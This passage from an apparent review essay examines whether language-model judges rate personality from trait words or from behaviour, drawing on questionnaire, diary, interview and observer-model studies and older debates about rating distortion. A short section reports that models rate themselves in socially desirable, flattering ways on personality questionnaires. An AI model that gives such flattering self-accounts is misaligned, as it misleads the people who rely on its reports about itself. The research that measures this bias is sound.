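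The two methods also ranked the traits differently. The BFI-44 and BFI-10 rankings had an average correlation of 0.77 with each other, but the ranking from reply probabilities correlated at only 0.26 with the BFI-44 and 0.11 with the BFI-10.

Role-play instructions also affected the two measures differently. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an 80-year-old or a left-wing person, the models' questionnaire answers about values mostly shifted in line with group differences in European survey data. The reply probabilities shifted too, but with no overall relation to those human differences.

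For the Big Five, the missing pattern in the replies is weak evidence about models, because people hardly show it either. Song and colleagues derived tags from half of the raters and examined the average similarity ratings of the other half. Replies with the same value tag got somewhat similar ratings, but the effect was not statistically significant for replies with the same trait tag.

### Recognizing traits in items and in replies

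Song and colleagues suspected that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can identify the trait each item describes. A model that recognizes "has a forgiving nature" as an Agreeableness item can answer it in line with the other Agreeableness items, even if it would behave differently in a conversation.

To test this, they showed models one item and one definition at a time and asked whether the item measures that trait or value. They did the same with the Value Portrait pairs, counting a "yes" as correct if the pair had the corresponding tag. They left out one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-20B, because it often gave no answer. The last column of the table gives the F1 that a model would get by always answering "yes", which depends on how often "yes" is correct.

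| Material | Mean F1 of seven models | F1 for always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 (traits) | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| BFI-10 (traits) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| PVQ-40 (values) | 0.69 | about 0.18 |
| PVQ-21 (values) | 0.72 | about 0.18 |
| Value Portrait (traits and values) | 0.09 | about 0.12 |

The models recognized the questionnaire items easily but did no better on the replies than they would have by answering "yes" every time. More capable models were not better at judging the replies. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest F1 on BFI-44 items, 0.98, but the lowest on the Value Portrait replies, 0.05. Agreeableness was the easiest trait to recognize in the replies, though no model's F1 exceeded 0.27. Song and colleagues suggest that the many interpersonal conflicts in the queries gave the models a weak hint about this trait.

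The sentence encoder had the same difficulty. It matched 26% of the trait-tagged replies to the right definition, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

The models scored 0.83 when the text contained trait words and 0.09 when it didn't, but this gap is weaker evidence for the vocabulary view than it seems. The tags record who identified with a reply, whereas the models had to say what the reply measures. When a model is asked whether the reply about height measures Agreeableness, "no" is a sensible answer, but the scoring counts it as an error.

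The prompts also differed. For a BFI-44 item, the prompt asked whether the item measures the trait and mentioned that some items are reverse-scored. For a Value Portrait pair, the prompt asked whether the pair "primarily" measures the trait or value. A pair can have several tags, so a model that answered "yes" only for the main tag would miss the others.

Most importantly, Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give people the recognition test, so we don't know whether 0.09 is a failure of language models or about what people would score too.

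People might struggle too, though the evidence is indirect. Before building Value Portrait, Han, Choi and colleagues took 20 items from ValueNet, a dataset in which crowdworkers had labeled short statements with the values they express. For each item, they asked 40 new people whether they would do or say such a thing, and correlated the answers with those people's values. The crowdworkers' label matched the correlations for only one of the 20 items. The sample is small and covers values rather than traits, but it suggests that the qualities people see in a text are quite different from those of the people who identify with it.

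### Rewriting the items

Items and replies differ in many ways, including length, topic and the meaning of the labels. Song and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, rewriting all 44 BFI-44 items and all 40 PVQ-40 items to make the construct less obvious. Each rewritten item kept the original's intended trait or value, answer scale and scoring direction.

For the BFI-44, this mostly meant replacing a trait word with something a person does:

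| Original item | Trait | Rewritten item |
|---|---|---|
| is talkative | Extraversion | keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say |
| does a thorough job | Conscientiousness | reads a document down to the last page before signing off on it |
| is a reliable worker | Conscientiousness | delivers what was promised on the day it was promised |
| gets nervous easily | Neuroticism | feels their heart race when the phone rings from an unknown number |
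| has few artistic interests | Openness (reverse-scored) | walks past the gallery to get to the food court |

The eight models then answered the new items about themselves, and Song and colleagues repeated the recognition test. (The original BFI-44 score here is 0.85 instead of 0.83 because this test included GPT-OSS-20B.)

| Measure | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten |
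|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition by models (F1) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Correct matches by the sentence encoder | 77% | 48% | 78% | 43% |
| Structure in self-ratings (η²) | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.526 | 0.432 |
| η² expected from random labels | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

On the BFI-44, the structure weakened in all eight models, and its excess over the random level shrank by nearly two thirds. In four models, the remaining structure was no longer distinguishable from chance. The effect on the PVQ-40 was smaller. Structure weakened in only five of the eight models, and the average change was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

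The rewriting also brought the questionnaire somewhat closer to the models' replies. The average correlation between the trait ranking from the BFI-44 and the ranking from reply probabilities rose from 0.26 to 0.46. This figure is noisy because there are only five traits to rank, but one would expect such an increase if trait words had distorted the original answers.

The wording of an item clearly affects how consistently models describe themselves, but it is less clear that this is because they recognize the trait. If it were, the models that recognize items best should have the most structure in their answers, and the published figures show the opposite. GPT-OSS-120B recognized nearly every BFI-44 item but had an η² of only 0.15. Gemma3-4B was the worst at recognition, with an F1 of 0.67, and had the highest η², at 0.79. Across the seven models in the first recognition test, the rank correlation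 between recognition and η² is −0.75. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't fit the recognition explanation.

A model could instead produce structure by picking the flattering answer each time. The eight models rated themselves an average of 2.4 out of 5 on Neuroticism and between 4.0 and 4.6 on the other four traits. That pattern alone creates a lot of variation between traits, and a model only has to identify which answer sounds good to produce it.

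Rewriting may have made this harder to tell, since saying that your heart races when an unknown number calls is less of an admission than saying that you get nervous easily. Song and colleagues think that recognizing the construct helps models give socially desirable answers, so the two explanations overlap. But a judge that confuses traits would make different mistakes from one that favors likable people.

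Song and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Average η² rose from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original PVQ-40 but stayed at about 0.45 on the rewritten items. This suggests that the training made the models respond more strongly to recognizable value words. The BFI-44 showed no consistent pattern of this kind, so the result doesn't extend to personality traits.

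### From questionnaires to judges

In these experiments, models rate themselves on questionnaires or say what an item is designed to measure, but they do not score a text for a trait. By contrast, *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge to estimate a speaker's Big Five traits as "perceived from its generated utterances", and does not treat these estimates as the speaker's true personality.

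The consistency results are the hardest to apply to judges. A model that rates itself as helpful because the item says "helpful" is answering a question about itself, where self-flattery can bias the rating. That bias doesn't apply when the model judges someone else's reply. It might still favor likable writers, but showing that would require separate evidence.

The recognition results are more relevant, because recognition and judging both require a model to connect a text with a trait, such as "reads a document down to the last page" with conscientiousness. The fall from 0.85 to 0.68 suggests that trait words make this connection easier. If so, a judge should be more accurate, and perhaps give more extreme scores, when a text names the trait.

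But 0.68 is still about twice what a model would get by always answering "yes". A judge that only matched trait words should have done far worse on items such as "delivers what was promised on the day it was promised". Memorized questionnaires can't easily explain the result either, because the wording was new. This is fairly strong evidence against the view that models respond only to trait vocabulary.

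The rewritten items are an easy version of the test one could build from Buss and Craik's lists of acts. Song and colleagues wrote each item to express one trait, and some items nearly define their trait. For example, keeping a conversation going when others have nothing left to say is close to what "talkative" means.

The sentence encoder still correctly matched 48% of the rewritten items, so general similarity in meaning accounts for some of the models' success. The rest may come from having learned what the acts imply about a person.

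Han, Choi and colleagues found a different kind of support for the vocabulary view in their first attempt to build their dataset. They asked GPT-4o to write replies that express a particular value without naming it. Only nine of 80 such replies correlated with the intended value. For example, GPT-4o was asked to express Power in a reply to a lonely person, and it advised the person to "gain recognition in communities to elevate your social standing".

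This is essentially the definition of Power (social status, prestige and control over others) rephrased as advice. Han, Choi and colleagues found it forced, and think that GPT-4o put too much weight on the words in its prompt. A model that expresses Power by rephrasing its definition might also look for similar wording when it judges, and miss people who pursue status without talking about it. But that is a guess from one example, and the low success rate depends on the same similarity ratings that linked a reply about height to Agreeableness.

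The most relevant result on actual judging comes from Geng and colleagues, who had GPT-4.1-mini score how strongly Qwen's role-played responses expressed a given trait. They also showed 100 of the responses to human annotators, who weren't told which end of the scale Qwen was portraying. The annotators agreed with each other on 76% of the responses, and the judge agreed with them on 73%.

The situations mentioned neither end of the scale, so much of the judge's evidence was what the character said or did. However, Qwen may have repeated trait words from its prompts, in which case vocabulary could explain part of the agreement.

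## The view that judges read behavior as human observers do

To check someone's questionnaire answers, psychologists often ask a friend, relative or colleague to rate the person on the same items. They call the result an informant report. The informant infers the person's traits from behavior they have seen, such as turning up late or keeping a promise. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which informant reports predicted academic and job performance better than self-reports did.

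According to the observer view, a model judge does something similar with a text. It has learned which acts express which traits, so it can recognize recomputing a total as careful even when nobody says so. If the view is right, a judge's scores should agree with human observers' scores of the same text and match people's self-ratings about as well as a friend's ratings do. Models' success with rewritten questionnaire items such as "delivers what was promised on the day it was promised" gives the view some support, but those items were single sentences written to express a trait.

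### Diaries and streams of thought

The most prominent evidence comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. People in one sample said whatever was on their mind, and people in the other recorded short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, scored the transcripts for the Big Five without training on the task.

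Wright and colleagues compared the scores with the participants' own questionnaire answers. The two agreed about as well as, or better than, people's self-ratings usually agree with ratings by others who know them. The average of all the models' scores agreed best. The scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health outcomes.

The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do. Further down, the university acknowledges that the study relied on self-ratings from a little over 160 people and did not test the models against friends or family. The figures for friends and family come from other research.

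*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* goes further and cites the study as evidence that models can match human personality judgments as well as familiar informants can, although the human judgments in the study were people's judgments of themselves. The paper uses this evidence to help justify replacing human observers with a model judge.

The task was also unusual for an observer, because the instructions asked the models to answer as the speaker would. A model can imitate someone's self-description well without accurately judging their behavior. Someone who writes in a diary that they are hopelessly disorganized will probably say so on the questionnaire too, and a model can simply copy the claim.

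*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for the diary sample, though for signs of mental illness instead of the Big Five. The 108 participants each recorded about 15 diaries, averaging 120 words, on the most significant event of the day. They were asked to describe what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Six models then rated each entry from 0 to 100 on five domains, including antagonism and negative affectivity (a tendency to feel distress).

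Across the five domains, the models' average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.42 with the participants' daily self-ratings. Ringwald and colleagues compare this with correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them in earlier reviews. The models' ratings had a lower correlation, 0.28, with a questionnaire from the start of the study.

Ringwald and colleagues argue that models can recognize symptoms a speaker only implies. "I keep doing things I'm supposed to enjoy, but nothing lands anymore" names no symptom but clearly describes a loss of pleasure. When they asked GPT-5 to justify its ratings, it cited one person's lack of apprehension before a move as a sign of low negative affectivity. A judge that only looked for trait words would have had nothing to go on there. (They caution that such explanations come after the fact and are not direct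 evidence of how the model reached its rating.)

Vocabulary could still account for part of the agreement. The instructions asked people how they felt, and the highest correlation, 0.61, was for negative affectivity, which the models could have rated largely from words like "anxious" and "upset". Antagonism was harder for the models to rate. Their ratings of it reflected less narcissism and impulsiveness than the self-ratings did. A roommate would know about such behavior, but Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't bring it up unless someone asks.

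### Model observers that talk to the subject

Huang and Hadfi used the informant idea to assess language models, with other models as the informants. Their procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o plays a character, the subject, with a level from 1 to 6 on each Big Five trait. The prompt conveys each level with three adjectives, such as "timid", "silent" and "unsociable" for low extraversion.
2. GPT-4o also plays 15 observers: five friends, five relatives and five people from work.
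3. For each subject and observer, a separate model writes five scenarios that should bring out the subject's personality, and the two talk their way through them.
4. Each observer receives its own dialogues and rates the subject on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. The subject rates itself on the same items.
5. The researchers average the 15 observers' ratings.

They did this for 100 subjects, for a total of 7,500 conversations. They then compared the ratings with the trait levels in the subjects' prompts, and with ratings by crowdworkers who had read dialogues between subjects and observers. The table shows rank correlations, which depend only on how the ratings order the subjects.

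| Comparison | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and self-rating | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Prompt and observers | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Human readers and self-rating | −0.25 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Human readers and observers | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The self-ratings follow the prompt almost perfectly, but the prompt contains trait adjectives and the questionnaire asks about the same traits, so the subject can answer without regard to anything it did in conversation. Huang and Hadfi conclude that self-ratings mainly reflect the prompt, while observer ratings capture how the subject acts. The observers agree better with human readers on average (0.59 against 0.37), although the human dataset was small and the self-ratings agreed slightly better with them on conscientiousness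 and extraversion.

The observers agree much better with the prompt than with people, which is more puzzling. On conscientiousness, their ratings correlate at 0.85 with the prompt but 0.43 with the human readers' ratings, and on neuroticism at 0.86 and 0.42. Noise in the human ratings could explain this. But GPT-4o played both the subject and the observers, so it may act out "organized" in a way that it readily recognizes and people do not. The subject may even have repeated adjectives from its prompt, and the observers could then have inferred the trait levels from those words.

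Adding observers helped up to about five to seven, and then the agreement leveled off. A standard formula for averaged ratings produces a similar curve. If any two observers' ratings correlate at r, the reliability of the average of N observers is:

reliability = N × r / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, for example, the reliability is 0.50 for one observer, 0.83 for five, 0.88 for seven and 0.94 for fifteen.

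The formula assumes that the observers make independent errors. If all fifteen overrate anyone who says "organized", their average will also be too high. Fifteen copies of GPT-4o with different names and family ties may well share such biases. Wright and colleagues averaged over models from different companies, which protects better against shared errors, though those models presumably learned from much of the same text.

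### Checks against human readers

A more direct test is to have people and the judge score the same texts. Geng and colleagues did this with Qwen's role-played responses. Four people read each response and chose one end of the trait scale, the other end, or "Hard to tell". The judge agreed with these readers almost as often as they agreed with one another (73% against 76%).

However, the human readers did not set a very high standard. If they chose the two ends equally often and seldom picked "Hard to tell", they would agree about half the time by chance, and both percentages would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.5. Geng and colleagues also used the judge only as a coarse filter, keeping responses that it scored above 70 or below 30. This is much easier than deciding which of two fairly conscientious chatbots is more conscientious.

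Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score texts from 0 to 100 for four traits, including "evil" and "humorous". They were studying when the directions representing such traits first appear in a network during training. In their example of an evil reply, the advice to someone who has found a neighbor's wallet is to take the cash and return the wallet empty. The reply contains no trait word, so a judge needs some idea of how evil people behave to score it correctly.

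Moskvoretskii and colleagues report high agreement between this judge and people. The significance of that agreement depends on how much the texts differ, because a judge may be able to distinguish blatant malice from its absence but not tell which of two mildly selfish replies is worse.

Even a fairly inaccurate judge can get easy comparisons right. If its scores contained random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, it would order two texts correctly 99% of the time when their true levels were 50 points apart, and 76% of the time when they were 15 points apart.

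Some researchers check a judge against a second model instead. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, o3-mini rescored dialogues that Gemini 2.5 Flash had judged, and the correlation between the two models' scores ranged from 0.50 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism. As the paper acknowledges, this agreement does not show that people would agree with either model.

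### When words and behavior point the same way

The main objection to the observer view is that trait words and behavior often occur together, and it applies even when human readers check the judge's scores. A character whose prompt says "organized" will probably make plans and also talk about being organized. If a judge gives it a high score for conscientiousness and human readers agree, we can't tell whether the judge responded to the plans or the talk.

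In a hypothetical set of 100 texts, half show conscientious behavior. The trait words match the behavior in 90 texts and conflict with it in the other ten, as in Reply A and Reply B. A judge that goes only by trait words and a human reader who goes only by behavior will agree on 90 texts. That is more agreement than Geng and colleagues found among their annotators, even though the judge ignores behavior. The two would disagree on all ten conflicting texts, so only those texts would show the difference between them.

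Even those ten texts might not reveal the problem, because people may also judge by trait words instead of behavior. A reader who sees "I am meticulous" and doesn't have the spreadsheet may believe it. The judge and the reader would then agree on Reply A, and both would be wrong. People move easily between acts and trait words. When Buss and Craik asked students for examples of dominant behavior, many answered with adjectives. According to the University of Michigan, researchers don't yet know whether AI and humans rely on the same signals.

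### Perceived personality as the goal

Defenders of this view can accept that people take shortcuts when they judge personality and deny that this is a problem. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* uses scores to estimate the personality that comes across in an agent's utterances, so human perception is the standard. If users find a chatbot more conscientious because it calls itself meticulous, a judge that gives it a higher score is correct, even if the chatbot makes arithmetic mistakes.

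This is a sensible goal for a company that wants its support chatbot to come across as patient. Models can also learn to predict evaluations of a text well. Chawota (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, reports an average correlation of 0.83 for models trained on direct evaluations of people's written answers. A judge that works from a prompt alone has had no such training, so we can't assume it would do as well.

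A score for perceived personality also needs evidence about what people perceive. No human raters judged the dialogues in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, and the self-ratings that Wright and colleagues used can't provide that evidence because they record how people see themselves.

It also matters whose perception the score is meant to match. A user who has just read Reply A may think the chatbot reliable, then change their mind an hour later after finding the duplicate rows. What psychologists call informants are more like the user after that discovery. If a judge matches only first impressions, its scores may be useful for designing a chatbot's manner, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the chatbot with the accounts.

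### Real interviews

Ordinary talk is a harder test than GPT-4o playing a timid character or a chatbot recommending theft, because it usually shows less personality. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, used interviews with 518 adults, who each spoke for about 15 minutes on topics such as the previous day and a difficult experience. GPT-4.1 mini scored each trait from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the scores with the participants' answers to the ten-item BFI-10.

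The best correlation for GPT-4.1 mini was 0.25. Asking it to reason about tone and wording before scoring made little difference. Zhu and colleagues also tried embeddings and models they trained on the interviews, but no method got above 0.26. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues later tested the newer GPT-5 mini on the same interviews and trained GPT-4.1 mini on four fifths of the participants in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (2026).

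| Trait | GPT-4.1 mini, prompt only | GPT-5 mini, prompt only | GPT-4.1 mini after training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.020 | −0.034 | −0.085, −0.138 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.250 | 0.158 | 0.686, 0.718 |
| Extraversion | 0.041 | −0.092 | 0.389, 0.172 |
| Agreeableness | 0.132 | 0.067 | 0.626, 0.631 |
| Neuroticism | 0.065 | −0.026 | 0.422, 0.403 |

With a prompt alone, the newer model did worse on every trait. The low reliability of the BFI-10, 0.43 to 0.69 in this sample, explains little of the shortfall. Dividing the best correlation, 0.25, by the square root of the reliability for conscientiousness raises it only to about 0.30.

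The prompted models also got the level of the scores wrong. GPT-5 mini's average error was more than 1.4 points for both conscientiousness and agreeableness. The participants' mean self-ratings on these traits were low, at 2.7 and 2.6, so a judge that gave nearly everyone high ratings would make errors of about this size.

Yang and Li (2026) found a bias in the same direction in *From direct scoring to cue integration*. They asked 374 people at workplace training sessions to talk about characters in a picture, and a model that scored the answers directly overestimated people who were low in agreeableness or conscientiousness. Two of the five questions asked which characters the speaker liked most and least, and most of those answers expressed ideals or moral judgments instead of describing the speaker. Yang and Li warn that a single overall score can mix such statements with self-description.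 For instance, a judge might rate someone as dutiful because they admire a dutiful character.

Results for other kinds of text fall between those for interviews and diaries, or above both. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored two years of Facebook activity. Their averaged scores correlated with self-ratings at 0.18 to 0.31, even after a correction for measurement error. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), where a model held the conversation itself and could ask follow-up questions, the correlations were 0.38 to 0.58.

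Zhu and colleagues suggest that the interview format may partly explain why their prompted models did so much worse than those of Wright and colleagues, whose participants spoke more freely. Text length is probably not the reason, since the interviews averaged 2,955 words, while the diaries that Ringwald and colleagues used had about 1,800 words per person. But those diaries covered about 15 different days, which is closer to the count of acts over time that Buss and Craik thought a trait judgment requires.

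The results after training suggest that the interviews contained information that the prompted models missed, though it may not have been information about conduct. The participants came from five earlier studies of different groups, including firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and first-year college students, and the interview questions differed between the groups. If average self-ratings also differed, a trained model could do well just by recognizing which group a participant belonged to.

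This explanation fits a result from Zhu and colleagues. When they predicted conscientiousness from embeddings, 82 training participants were enough for a correlation of 0.58, and adding more did not help. They suggest that this may be partly because they did not tune their regression's settings.

The interviews are strong evidence that a prompted judge cannot always replace a friend as a rater of personality. They are weaker evidence that it rates personality from a transcript less accurately than a stranger would, because its ratings were again compared with self-ratings, and people who read the same transcripts might have matched those no better.

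## The view that word meaning is a proper part of judging traits

In the 1960s and 1970s, the anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder made much the same accusation against human raters that model judges now face. They argued that personality ratings mostly reflect which words are similar in meaning, and only slightly how people behave. Their critics replied that nobody can describe behavior without using the meanings of words. If the critics are right, a model judge that relies on word meaning isn't necessarily making a mistake, and even a trait claim can be evidence.

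### "What is like what"

D'Andrade opened a 1965 essay by warning how easy it is "to confuse propositions about the world with propositions about language". Shweder (2020), in *Roy G. D'Andrade*, a memoir of his collaborator, explains the idea using extraversion. English speakers group "talkative", "adventurous" and "sociable" because the words have similar meanings, and raters then report that the qualities occur together in people. But a reclusive person may well be talkative at a dinner party, and someone who is anxious on airplanes may be no more anxious than others in a dentist's chair.

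The systematic distortion hypothesis holds that people who rate behavior from memory replace "what goes with what" (which behaviors the same people tend to show) with "what is like what" (which descriptions are similar in meaning).

The psychologist Walter Mischel made a related criticism of traits. Direct observation shows that children who often seek a teacher's help are not typically the ones who seek attention or physical closeness, although all three behaviors sound like "dependency". Yet such behaviors correlate strongly when people rate them from memory.

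To test the hypothesis, researchers need three numbers for each pair of behaviors:

1. Observers record behavior as it happens, and the researchers compute how strongly the two behaviors correlate across people.
2. The same observers later rate everyone from memory, and the researchers compute the correlation again.
3. Judges say how similar the two descriptions are in meaning.

The researchers then compare the three sets of numbers. In 1979 Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies of this kind, and Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, report the averages. The correlations from memory had an average correlation of 0.75 with similarity in meaning. The correlations from recorded behavior had an average correlation of only 0.26 with similarity in meaning and about 0.25 with the correlations from memory.

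Theodore Newcomb's 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp shows how large the gap between recorded behavior and later ratings can be. Loud expressions of delight or disapproval correlated 0.08 with talking a lot at the table in the observers' records, but 0.92 in their later ratings. The observers also agreed almost as well about behavior that at most one of them had seen, such as bed-making (0.64), as about behavior that many had seen (0.71). Newcomb concluded that if guesses were this uniform, the other ratings might be almost as invalid.

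Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that these differences are organized into traits. Shweder even claimed that normal adults lack a concept of correlation.

### Calling an act "praise"

Romer and Revelle's first objection is that records of behavior also depend on word meaning. An observer who sees someone smile, make a positive remark or pat a person on the back has to decide whether this is "giving praise". That decision depends on what "praise" means and how it relates to other labels, since an act that fits "giving praise" will fit "offering encouragement" fairly well and "giving criticism" badly.

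Their second objection is that observers usually choose the label that fits an act best and give every other label a zero. An act recorded as dominant then gets the same zero for extraverted as for submissive.

Romer and Revelle illustrate this with eight traits arranged in a circle: dominant, arrogant, cold, introverted, submissive, unassuming, warm and extraverted. Each trait is similar in meaning to its neighbors and opposite to the trait across the circle. The correlation implied by two traits' meanings is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0.71 for neighbors, which are 45 degrees apart.

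Suppose an observer sees one act of each kind. With single labels, the dominant act gets a 1 for "dominant" and a 0 for everything else. If the observer instead rates each act on all eight traits, the dominant act gets 2 for "dominant", 1 for its two neighbors, 0 for "cold" and "warm", −1 for "introverted" and "unassuming", and −2 for "submissive". The two methods give very different correlations across the eight acts:

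| Pair of traits | Implied by meaning | Single labels | Ratings on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant, extraverted | 0.71 | −0.14 | 0.67 |
| Dominant, cold | 0 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Dominant, introverted | −0.71 | −0.14 | −0.67 |
| Dominant, submissive | −1 | −0.14 | −1 |

With n labels and one act for each, single-label coding always gives any two labels a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −1/7 here, whether they are synonyms or opposites. The correlation approaches zero as the number of labels grows. Romer and Revelle add that collecting more observations doesn't remove the bias if people behave consistently.

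A milder form of this problem may affect Buss and Craik's finding that dominant and submissive acts are almost uncorrelated. Forbidding someone to leave the room added to a student's count of dominant acts but took nothing off the count of submissive ones, so the method could not record that a dominant act is also an unsubmissive one. Still, it did not force the correlation toward zero as single labels do, because a student could report any number of acts from both lists.

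### Eight observers and a man named Rick

Romer and Revelle then ran a small experiment with eight graduate students in psychology. The students read 32 sentences about eight fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Each man had one of the eight traits, and all four sentences about him expressed it.

Four of the students chose the best of the eight labels for each sentence, and the other four rated each sentence on all eight traits from 1 to 7. Afterward, everyone rated the men from memory on all eight traits. Romer and Revelle compared the correlations between traits at each stage with those implied by the circle.

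| Comparison of trait correlations | Single labels | Ratings on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate coding and memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Immediate coding and meaning | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Memory and meaning | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The students who used single labels reproduced Shweder and D'Andrade's pattern, in which memory follows meaning more closely than the immediate record does. The pattern disappeared among the students who rated every trait. For them, meaning could have influenced memory entirely through the immediate record. If so, the match between memory and meaning should be about 0.71 × 0.91 = 0.65, and it was 0.63.

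This shows that single labels can make memory look distorted, but not that they did so in the seven earlier studies. The fictional men were perfectly consistent, unlike real people. Their "behavior" also consisted of adjectives such as "self-confident", so the students had little information except the meanings of trait words.

One of Shweder and D'Andrade's studies is harder to explain this way. Its observers coded a videotaped family and could give an act more than one label. Similar categories still correlated at −0.17 on average in the immediate codes, compared with 0.31 in the ratings from memory. Romer and Revelle suspect that the observers mostly used one label per act anyway, but had no record of the instructions.

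One student's results also suggest that word meaning can replace memory. The student rated the men on every trait from memory, but these scores correlated only 0.11 with the student's original scores. The correlations between traits still matched those from the first coding at 0.92. The student had largely forgotten which man was which but still knew how the traits were related. Romer and Revelle accept that raters sometimes distort what they saw, but claim that the distortion need not be large enough to make the ratings invalid.

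### Adjectives and verbs

Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, thought both sides had overlooked the kind of word on the rating scale. In their example, someone walks into a supermarket, puts caviar in a bag, pockets something else, jokes with the cashier and leaves. Verbs can describe all of this. Calling the person "dishonest" is an interpretation, which we would withdraw on learning that the person owns the supermarket, even though the description would still be true.

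A person can agree and disagree, or laugh and cry, within one conversation. But "honest" and "dishonest" contradict each other as descriptions of a person, even though one person can act both ways. Semin and Greenslade therefore expected similarity in meaning to affect ratings on adjectives much more than ratings on verbs.

They asked 225 students to imagine a typical extravert, a typical introvert or just "a person" in one of five situations: a pub, a seminar, an ice hockey match, a demonstration or everyday life. Each student saw one of the 15 combinations and rated how often the person would do ten things, including joking, criticizing, smoking and laughing. They also rated how well six adjectives applied, including "reserved", "lively" and "talkative". Another 30 students judged how similar the words were in meaning.

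For adjectives, the average correlation between similarity in meaning and co-occurrence in the ratings was 0.83. For verbs it was 0.24, and it never exceeded 0.52 in any of the 15 combinations. The situation also had a clear effect on the ratings for eight of the ten verbs but only one of the six adjectives. (The published averages make the extravert reserved and the introvert lively, so the adjective scale is probably reversed in the table. Reversing all six adjectives would not change the correlations between them.)

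Whether a study supports the systematic distortion hypothesis can therefore depend on the wording of its scale. Ratings of how lively and talkative someone is closely follow the meanings of those words, but ratings of how often the person jokes and laughs mostly don't. According to Semin and Greenslade, nearly all the studies that supported the hypothesis used adjectives or a mixture of adjectives and verbs.

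However, the students imagined people instead of remembering them, and there was no actual behavior to compare their ratings with. The 0.83 shows that adjective ratings follow meaning, but we can't tell from these figures whether the adjective ratings are wrong or whether the verb ratings, at 0.24, are accurate. The students may have based their verb ratings on stereotypes of how introverts behave in pubs.

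*The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons* (Semin and Fiedler, 1988), a follow-up, divided the verbs into three classes and used ten words of each kind. The results followed the expected order, but the figure for adjectives was less than half the earlier figure.

| Kind of word | Examples | Correlation with similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that describes an action | phone, tickle | 0.05 |
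| Verb that interprets an action | attack, threaten | 0.14 |
| Verb for a state of mind | like, envy | 0.21 |
| Adjective | patient, vain | 0.39 |

The contrast between adjectives and verbs therefore looks real, but its size depends a lot on the words and the imagined people. It is also a matter of degree, because someone who uses a verb like "threaten" has already interpreted what happened.

### When similar descriptions go together in people

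Judging traits by word meaning would do little harm if behaviors with similar descriptions occurred in the same people. Semin and Krahé (1988), in *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, asked 60 students how similar in meaning the two behavior descriptions in each of 21 pairs were. One pair was how neatly someone keeps a desk and how thoroughly they take class notes. Earlier researchers had measured how strongly the same behaviors correlate in real people.

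The students' average judgments of meaning matched the observed correlations at 0.86 for conscientiousness, 0.68 for friendliness and 0.61 for extraversion. Individual students' judgments matched them less closely, averaging 0.61, 0.42 and 0.34. In a second experiment, students told that the descriptions came from 30 days of observation gave much the same answers as those told five days. This suggests that they were judging the words, as instructed, rather than the reliability of the observations.

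Semin and Krahé conclude that "what is like what" can correspond to "what goes with what", contrary to Shweder and D'Andrade. Their evidence is thin. They used only seven pairs of behaviors for each trait, and the pairs ranged from unrelated to strongly related, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

They suggest that the match arises because researchers use their knowledge of language to choose which behaviors to study. Someone studying conscientiousness picks bed-making and class attendance because both sound conscientious. This explains why the behaviors in such a study seem to belong together, but not why pairs with more similar meanings also correlated more strongly in people. A simpler explanation, in the spirit of the lexical hypothesis, is that language partly records which behaviors people have seen together.

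Personality psychologists later rejected the strong form of the systematic distortion hypothesis. Srivastava writes in *The Five-Factor Model Describes the Structure of Social Perceptions* that researchers eventually disproved the view that traits exist only in observers' heads. But he also criticizes psychologists who then treated ratings as a direct record of what people are like.

Srivastava compares traits to colors. The colors people report usually correspond well to the light reaching their eyes, but they also depend on how vision works, and some conditions produce errors. He adds that he has never heard of a way to choose which behaviors to measure without relying on human perception. If he is right, no record of conduct used to test a model judge can be entirely free of interpretation, although some are much less interpretive than others.

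### From human raters to model judges

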